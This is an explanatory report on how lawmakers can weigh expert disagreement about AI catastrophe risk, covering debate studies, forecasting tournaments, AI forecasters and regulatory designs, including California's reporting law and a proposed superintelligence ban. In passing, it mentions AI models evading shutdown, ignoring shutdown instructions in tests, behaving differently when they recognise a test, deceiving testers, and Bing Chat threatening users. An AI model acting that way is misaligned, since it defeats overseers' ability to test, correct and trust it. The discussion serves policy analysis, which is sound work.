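### The 2026 replication

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic comparison with a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people spread over five versions of the experiment. The questions covered ten subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules. About half the participants began with a false belief about the subject, for instance that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

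Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again. It fell from 51% to 49% among the 80 who heard a single adviser, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. The main result of the COVID-19 study therefore held up with different questions and a different AI system.

However, 58% (53 of 92 people) is not much better than guessing. A group tossing coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time. People who began with the false belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong. The pattern of changes is evidence that people did not just guess again, which would also improve the score of a group that starts below 50%. Of the 54 people who were wrong at first, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right (11%) switched to the wrong one. Random guessing would have moved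 both groups at about the same rate.

Some participants also discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy afterwards was about 63%. Combining the votes of three people who had read the same debate separately gave about the same accuracy, 62.5%. A committee that is short of time might lose little by having members write down their conclusions before they talk.

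AI judges in the same study gave much less consistent results. Debate helped GPT-5.2 but significantly reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied AI judges on coding and logic problems. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. One independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. No one has shown that this holds for people, but if it does, a legislator may gain more from one good written objection, and an hour spent checking it, than from a long exchange between experts.

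### Why the questions have known answers

Nearly all these experiments ask questions whose answers the researchers already know, because they couldn't score the responses otherwise. Carro and colleagues explain that the subjects people hold the strongest beliefs about, such as divisive political issues, often have no agreed answer. An experiment on such a subject could show that a debate changed people's minds, but not that it improved their judgment.

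A judge's task is probably easier when the question has a known answer than in an open dispute like the one over AI catastrophe. When researchers have settled a question, the debater with the true answer can usually cite a measurement or a published result. In an open dispute, the better argument may rest on evidence that nobody has collected yet, and the wrong side may have the more impressive studies today, so a person who judges the available evidence perfectly could still choose the wrong side.

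The questions are also short. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are difficult because the subjects are unfamiliar, not because answering them takes many steps of reasoning. Someone can judge a claim about cloth masks with one or two facts, while Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each later one depending on those before it.

Long arguments cause a problem for debate. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, which are long, plausible and wrong somewhere, although nobody can find the mistake. An honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step fails. The judge then sees one debater with a detailed case and another who can only object in general terms. Sceptics who distrust the long argument for AI catastrophe without rejecting a particular premise could be in this position. They could also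 be wrong, and a lay judge would find it very hard to tell the difference.

Finally, the debaters in these studies were copies of one system, so they were about equally skilled. Experts vary in how well they argue, and the more skilled one may be on the wrong side. None of these experiments measured how much extra skill it takes to overcome an opponent's advantage of being right.

### An experiment that would settle more

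Researchers could test lay judges on disputes that experts have since settled. They would collect only what each side had published by a certain date, such as the evidence on silicone breast implants in 1996. Advocates would argue from that record alone, and lay judges would state the probability that each side was right. The researchers could then score those probabilities against the answer experts eventually reached. They would need obscure disputes, because people would recognise the famous ones. They would also need to set a rule for choosing disputes in advance, so that nobody could select the cases where the better argument happened to win.

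The experiment should also compare the main methods. One group of judges would see only the experts' credentials, funding and track records, and another would see only their arguments, with the names removed. A third would see both, and a fourth would get a survey of expert opinion from that date. If the second group did no better than the first, legislators would have little reason to spend time on the arguments. If each person judged one dispute, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. Carro and colleagues had 80 to 92 in each of their single-judge groups.

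A companion experiment could vary the length of the argument. Researchers would write arguments of two, four and eight steps and put a mistake in one step of half of them. Some judges would hear from an opponent who knows where the mistake is, and others from an opponent who knows only that there is one. The more skilled debater would sometimes argue the right side and sometimes the wrong one. If judges could still find the mistake in eight-step arguments when the opponent didn't know where it was and the more skilled debater was on the wrong side, the case for checking long arguments step by step would be much stronger. If their accuracy fell to chance beyond four steps, a legislator would do better to ask experts about one premise at a time and rely on other evidence to judge the argument as a whole.

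## Does accuracy on short-term questions show who is right about long-term risk?

A legislator who can't follow a six-step argument can still check which group of forecasters has been right more often. It seems sensible to trust that group more on questions nobody can check yet, and Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about whom to believe. But in the AI dispute, each side can quote the other's worst predictions, such as Hinton's about radiologists or LeCun's about the object on a table. A forecasting tournament is a fairer comparison because everyone answers the same questions before the outcomes are known.

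A tournament also gives novices a record they can check, since anyone can look up whether an AI system won a medal. But the questions also have to be relevant to long-term risk, which is harder to arrange. Huang, in *Track Records*, suggests that success with electric cars might be evidence of future success with electric helicopters. Skill at predicting AI's exam results might likewise be evidence of skill at predicting human extinction, but nobody knows how strong that evidence is.

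Even a perfect record can mislead people once they copy whoever holds it. Huang simulated scientists who estimated the bias of a coin from their own tosses and could see how well everyone else had predicted earlier tosses. When they also adopted the opinions of those with the best records, they became less accurate overall and worse at recognising who was accurate, because they settled too early on a few people's views. This is a good reason to have experts answer alone first, as Delphi and IDEA studies do.

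### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts and 172 questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The institute's summary with Rose Hadshar gives these medians for AI:

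| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Yet when the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

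The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning, but few people changed their minds. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One had waited more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and had forgotten the subject by the time they answered. Another doubted that comment threads could work for such complicated questions.

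The experts may also have been unusually worried people. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. This is weak evidence that the low estimates are right. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. If a community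 shares a mistake, the people who predict that mistake most accurately get the best scores.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four were about AI. Three of these were about its scores on tests of competition mathematics, multiple-choice exams and questions about long texts. The fourth was about when it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

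| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The last column shows how strongly each result favours the experts' view of AI progress. If the four results were independent, someone who began undecided could multiply the ratios and get odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended largely on how fast language models would improve after 2022, so together they may provide little more evidence than one result. That would make the odds perhaps 3 or 4 to 1.

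The experts had no such advantage on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' forecasts were further off. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

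Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules predict both well. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

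The institute then compared each person's accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. Therefore, neither the sceptics nor the people who fear extinction can use these scores to dismiss the other side.

Accuracy on short-term questions could still be related to good judgment about long-term risk. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If luck accounted for half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would shrink to about 0.14, and the study could easily miss it.

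### Mathematics and task length in 2026

Experts have continued to underestimate AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly LEAP surveys. In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives more exact 2030 medians of 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters.

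About fourteen months later, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so one surprise doesn't discredit the forecast, but the error is in the same direction as the four in the tournament.

The question hasn't formally resolved, because the Clay Mathematics Institute has to recognise the solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof on his own website, in a computer language rather than as a conventional paper. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but defends an unhurried evaluation and wants people to understand the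 proof. The only earlier prize came seven years after publication. The answer for 2030 could therefore still be "no", even though AI found the proof in 2026.

The forecasters are hard to score because those who gave low probabilities had different reasons. Some thought AI couldn't do such creative mathematics, and they were wrong. Others had read the two-year rule, and they may turn out to be right about the prize. A legislator who looked only at the probabilities would give both groups the same score.

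The LEAP panel's forecast for task length went out of date within weeks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete at a given success rate. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP's median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

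*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure may be for a success rate below 80%, so it isn't directly comparable with the panel's forecast. But if the 80% horizon has doubled at that rate since May, it will reach about 14 hours by the end of December, four times what the experts expected.

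People who worry about AI have also underestimated its progress. In January 2026, Cotra expected that by the end of the year AI models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March a model had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software looked much too conservative.

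The measurements are open to dispute. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI does in real work. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI found inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google found. A sceptic who expected slow progress at messy work could therefore claim a better record than METR's tests would give them.

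### Faster progress and greater danger

Underestimating AI's abilities is mainly a mistake about when powerful AI will arrive. It matters a great deal when judging how long a government has to prepare, but much less when judging whether such AI would kill people. The organisers of the 2022 tournament partly separated the two questions in a follow-up survey, which asked participants to assume that AGI, defined roughly as cheap AI able to replace human labour entirely, would exist by 2070.

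| Median forecast of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Assuming AGI more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, but it raised the experts' estimate too. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it, so most of the disagreement remained. The comparison is rough because the follow-up questions didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction, and only 23 experts answered them. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration similarly expected very capable AI this century but saw almost no chance of catastrophe.

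The forecasting errors may still be some evidence about danger. Many sceptics forecast both AI progress and AI risk by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. This assumption has now failed repeatedly on AI progress, so a legislator has reason to trust it somewhat less on AI risk. But it worked well for climate technology, and a rule of always predicting no change beat individual forecasters across the tournament's questions.

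Forecasts of small probabilities are also very hard to score. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by 2100, and the experts gave 97%. If humanity survives, that would shift the odds in the superforecasters' favour by a factor of only 1.03. A forecaster would have to give a 3% chance to each of about 100 independent dangers of this kind, and see none of them happen, before the record cast serious doubt on those forecasts (0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 5%).

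Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock still helped run the tournament, which was reasonable because nobody could measure the link between short-term and long-term accuracy without first collecting forecasts.

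### AI forecasters

An AI forecaster might give legislators a source that belongs to neither side and whose past forecasts have been scored. Such a system is usually a general model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, inside a program that guides it through research. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander judged that the best systems and the best human superforecasters performed too similarly to rank clearly. His Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system had come third in the latest Metaculus Cup, a tournament with about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars.

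These systems are also cheap. One took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance of halving respiratory infections in the United States by 2040. A second system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. A committee could afford to check dozens of an expert's short-term predictions this way before a hearing.

But an AI forecaster's record, like a human's, doesn't show how well it predicts catastrophes. Alexander notes that there is little evidence about how these systems handle long-term or very unusual events. He asked two of them how likely a treaty was between the United States and China to slow AI, with technical checks on data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. His own movement is spending heavily to bring about such a treaty. He dismissed the forecasts because he thought the question was outside what the systems are good at, but admitted that it looked bad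 to reject them the first time they seriously challenged his views. He may be right, but a legislature should decide before it sees the answers which kinds of question it will trust an AI forecaster on.

AI forecasters are also less independent than they seem. The companies that build the underlying models have a financial interest in how governments answer questions about AI risk, and two forecasting systems that use the same model may share its errors. An AI system's reassurance is also weak evidence against the worry that advanced AI might deceive people. Models may also be worse at weighing long arguments than at predicting elections. According to the Newsroom America report *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. A committee that wants an AI estimate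 of catastrophic risk should at least ask systems built on several companies' models, give each system a briefing from both camps, and publish the full range of answers.

AI forecasting can also help test one side's case. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can do. This is one of their reasons for doubting that AI will far surpass people at most real-world tasks. It would be weaker if AI systems forecast much better than trained people, and stronger if the systems level off near the best humans. Alexander expects a clear answer within two years. This test is more useful than another exam score because the two sides disagree about the premise it tests.

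### The questions that resolve in 2030

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' view of timing by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 / 0.91). Other questions depend less on one man's opinion, such as those about labour force participation in rich countries and software's share of the American economy.

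The 2030 results will also show whether people who forecast well over two or three years forecast well over eight. If they do, short-term scores will deserve more weight in choosing between estimates for 2100, although those estimates look about eighty years ahead. If not, there will be no good reason to use short-term scores for that choice.

The answers to these questions will provide little evidence about danger. Both groups thought an AI catastrophe by 2030 very unlikely, so if none happens, that will hardly favour either side. The best crux from the 2023 collaboration, about models that can copy themselves and evade shutdown, is much closer to what the two sides dispute. Legislators could ask both sides to forecast events of this kind that happen often enough to produce a meaningful score within a parliamentary term. For example, they could ask how often AI agents will ignore a shutdown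 instruction in independent tests, or how many serious incidents developers will report next year.

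## Can a decision be made while experts still disagree?

Legislators and judges will have to make many decisions about AI before the tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. Sometimes the estimates of experts on both sides lead to the same choice, and a legislature can then act without knowing who is right.

### Standards of proof

A *standard of proof* is how sure a court must be of a claim before acting on it. In most American civil cases, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than false, which lawyers usually read as a probability above 50%. In a criminal case, the jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

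These standards reflect how bad each kind of mistake would be. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt, p, satisfies:

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10, or p > 10/11 ≈ 91%

In a dispute over money, a wrong decision is about equally bad for either side, so the threshold is 50%.

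In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic ended up putting the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. A court asked whether AI will cause such a catastrophe would find the claim unproven on either estimate. That standard of proof would be a bad way to set policy, because it would also allow a reactor with a 20% chance of melting down.

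Courts can deal with small risks when the claim is about the risk itself. In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, because the regulator had not shown a significant risk. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. The median sceptic's AI risk estimate of 0.12% is about one in 830, so even that might be high enough to justify regulation. However, Stevens also expected the regulator to support its finding with substantial evidence, and both AI estimates are largely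 judgement.

Legislators also have options that a trial judge usually lacks. They can pass a rule that expires after three years unless they renew it, or allow a product under conditions that they tighten later. A judge can't award damages on a trial basis. Legislators can act with less certainty when a measure is easy to reverse, because a mistake does less harm.

### What a safeguard is worth at 0.12% and at 20%

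Hand's reasoning works for legislation too. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, r the share of that risk that a safeguard removes, and c the safeguard's cost as a share of the loss the catastrophe would cause. The safeguard is worth buying if:

p × r > c, or p > c / r

Suppose two safeguards each remove a tenth of the risk, but one costs a hundred times as much as the other.

| | Cheap safeguard | Expensive safeguard |
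|---|---|---|
| Cost, as a share of the potential loss | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected loss avoided if the risk is 0.12% | 0.012% | 0.012% |
| Expected loss avoided if the risk is 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Worth buying if the risk is above | 0.1% | 10% |

Both safeguards are worth buying if the risk is 20%, but only the cheaper one is if the risk is 0.12%. A legislature could therefore adopt the cheaper safeguard without deciding which group is right, and would need to settle the dispute only to decide on the expensive one. If society valued the loss at $1,000 trillion, about eight years of world output, even the cheaper safeguard would cost $100 billion, and the expensive one would cost $10 trillion.

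The agreement on the cheap safeguard is also fragile. If the safeguard removed only 8% of the risk, the median sceptic would expect it to avoid 0.0096% of the loss, slightly less than it costs. The median sceptic puts the risk at 0.12%, but sceptics whose estimates are below 0.1% would refuse the safeguard even if it worked as promised.

The calculation leaves out any benefits that the safeguard delays or prevents. The LEAP panel expected far fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria if AI advances rapidly. If the cheap safeguard delayed benefits worth another 0.05% of the potential loss, its full cost would be 0.06%. It would then be worth buying only if the risk were above 0.6%, and the two groups would again disagree about whether to buy it.

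Side effects could matter even more. A strict rule might move development to a country with weaker safeguards, or leave only a few huge companies able to comply. Experts may also disagree about r, the amount by which the measure would reduce the risk. One might expect it to achieve almost nothing because AI is naturally easy to control, and another because no safeguard can hold a superhuman system. And anyone who counts all the generations that extinction would prevent can make the loss so large that almost any policy looks worthwhile, so the calculation no longer helps to choose between them.

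### How much evidence to demand first

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against mass casualties and other severe harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado similarly wants regulators to understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems, before they write new rules. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

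There is a good case for this. If a chatbot only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, restricting it has drawbacks and prevents little harm. Rules based on an imagined disaster may also regulate the wrong thing.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence favours inaction, partly because the companies facing regulation control much of the evidence. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some disasters also give little warning in the data. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it broke up on its tenth.

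Their best argument rests on the difference between substantive and process regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning some uses. *Process* regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register models, commission outside risk assessments or report incidents. Thin evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Without process rules, companies may avoid recording problems at all, since lawyers warn that an engineer's email about a defect can help a company's opponents win a lawsuit.

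Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare the AI debate with tobacco. They ask readers to guess which calls for more evidence came from recent opponents of AI regulation and which from defenders of cigarettes and fossil fuels, and it is hard to tell. But one of the quotations is from 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The tobacco industry was denying evidence that already existed, and nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 researchers had not listed their commercial affiliations. A legislator should know that, but it doesn't show that the researchers' argument is wrong.

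The ozone layer is a better precedent. In 1974 two chemists predicted that gases used in spray cans would damage it. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But the ban had two advantages that a pause in AI development lacks. Chemists could test much of the theory in a laboratory, and manufacturers had cheap substitutes.

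The two sides have since moved closer. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. Both sides can therefore support reporting and testing rules. They still disagree about what governments should do if the evidence remains thin while AI becomes much more capable.

### The precautionary principle

One answer is the *precautionary principle*. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions of the principle would require developers to prove that a product is safe before they release it.

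The standard objection to the precautionary principle, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has developed, is that precautions create risks too, so a strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and electricity prices rose. The economist Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that the higher prices led to more deaths than the accident by discouraging people from heating their homes.

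Some defenders, including the risk analyst Nassim Taleb, reserve the precautionary principle for harms from which humanity could not recover. Sunstein also accepts extra precaution against catastrophes, provided governments weigh its drawbacks. This narrower principle fits the case for caution about AI much better, but someone could reply that advanced AI might prevent a catastrophic pandemic. A legislator would then still have to judge how likely each disaster is. The Rio version requires measures to be cost-effective, so applying it would involve the same judgment.

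### Belief and plausibility

That calculation needs a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that a single probability is often the wrong thing to ask for, because it mixes randomness with ignorance. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank.

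| Measure | Question | Answer for the star |
|---|---|---|
| *Belief* | How much evidence is there that a star will come up? | 1/6 |
| *Plausibility* | How much is left after removing the evidence against it? | 4/6 |
| *Probability* | How likely is a star, judging by the sides you have seen? | 1/3 |

The gap between belief and plausibility comes from the three unseen sides. For AI, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then:

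belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another, working independently, is 20% certain. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. The plausibility is 100% because neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe.

Now suppose each expert meant the rest as belief that no catastrophe will happen. Multiplying their figures gives 3% for both expecting a catastrophe (0.15 × 0.20), 68% for both expecting none (0.85 × 0.80) and 29% for conflict between them. Yager's rule, a standard method, treats the conflict as ignorance, so the combined belief in a catastrophe is 3% and its plausibility is 32%. The same two answers, 15% and 20%, can therefore give a combined belief of 32% or 3%, depending on what the experts meant by the rest.

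Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. Any committee could ask these questions, and the answers would show whether a witness who says 20% has studied the matter closely or is mostly guessing.

The numbers are harder to use in a decision. Lohn shows that the 2023 study's two groups, which began with medians of 0.1% and 25%, could in principle share a belief of 0.05% and differ only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. In his example, the concerned group's plausibility would be 99.85%. A range from 0.05% to 99.85% includes the break-even points of both safeguards, so a legislator couldn't use it to decide whether to buy either. Plausibility also rises with ignorance, so almost any unstudied disaster looks plausible. Lohn accepts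 that the methods for combining experts can give varied and even paradoxical results, and that policymakers should treat these figures as sceptically as they treat probabilities.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators can also decide now what will happen if the evidence changes. A *trigger rule* brings a measure into force when a specified event occurs. For example, American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, except late in the trading day. Nobody has to settle whether a crash is coming, because the exchanges chose the threshold in advance and everyone can see the index.

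An AI rule would need an equally clear indicator, someone independent to measure it, and a condition for ending the action the rule triggers. Such a rule has political appeal because people who disagree about whether an event will happen may still agree on what to do if it does. A sceptic who thinks the trigger is unlikely also expects the rule to impose little burden.

But an event that experts find informative may not be a useful trigger. Suppose a legislature made the best crux from the 2023 study, whether models can copy themselves and evade shutdown, the trigger for the expensive safeguard. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 10%. Whatever the evaluators found, Blake, the sceptic, would still put the risk far below 10% and not want the safeguard, while Yael, the concerned participant, would still put it well above 10% and want it.

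The trigger could still be a reasonable compromise between Yael and Blake. Yael would get the safeguard in the situation that worries her most, and Blake thinks there is only a 15% chance of having to pay for it.

Whoever controls the measurement can also weaken the rule. For example, METR thinks Anthropic's July models may have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic itself set. A company that writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results can easily put off the consequences. Even an honest tester could miss that a threshold has been crossed if models behave differently when they recognise a test.

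### California's reporting law

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect in January 2026 and covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

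These are mostly process rules. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, but the reporting duties apply whether or not anyone has shown that this is likely. A sceptic can support the law as a fairly cheap way to find out whether the worries are justified. Newsom had also commissioned a report on AI policy, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, who all co-wrote the *Science* article. People on the evidence-first side therefore helped prepare the way for the kind of law that Casper and colleagues recommend.

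The law has weaknesses. Each large developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but some industry groups objected to states writing their own AI rules.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more ambitious bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban any AI system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has a full staff and clear rules. Developers of advanced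 AI would then need a federal charter. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a model needs extra testing and reporting, but it does not impose a pause.

The bill would go further and ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds deceiving humans, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and a system modifying its own functions.

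Several of these traits resemble steps in the argument for loss of control, and experts still dispute whether those steps lead to that outcome. The bill would make the traits a legal test. Suppose prosecutors charged a developer whose model had deceived its testers. The developer's expert might testify that such deception is a quirk of training and has nothing to do with superintelligence. If the court treated the list as conclusive, this testimony would be irrelevant, because Congress would already have settled the point. Prosecutors would have to prove the deception beyond reasonable doubt, but not the theory linking it to loss of control.

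Legislatures often ban things because of what they could lead to. Governments restrict the chemicals used to make nerve gas, for instance, and Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* compares its proposed penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But while chemists agree on which ingredients make nerve gas, experts don't agree on which traits of an AI system lead to superintelligence.

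The list may also cover systems that people already use. Reason points out that the sponsors, when announcing the bill, described today's models as able to hack into computers and to automate research to build smarter AI. By that description, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems, although Casar has said it would not pause all AI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the criminal penalties could reach 20 years in prison. They would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so a developer would want to know exactly what "greatly accelerate" means, and a numerical threshold would make that clearer.

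Some supporters work for the companies the bill would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out wonderfully or disastrously, and that nobody should gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, according to Cappelletti. Casar argues that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

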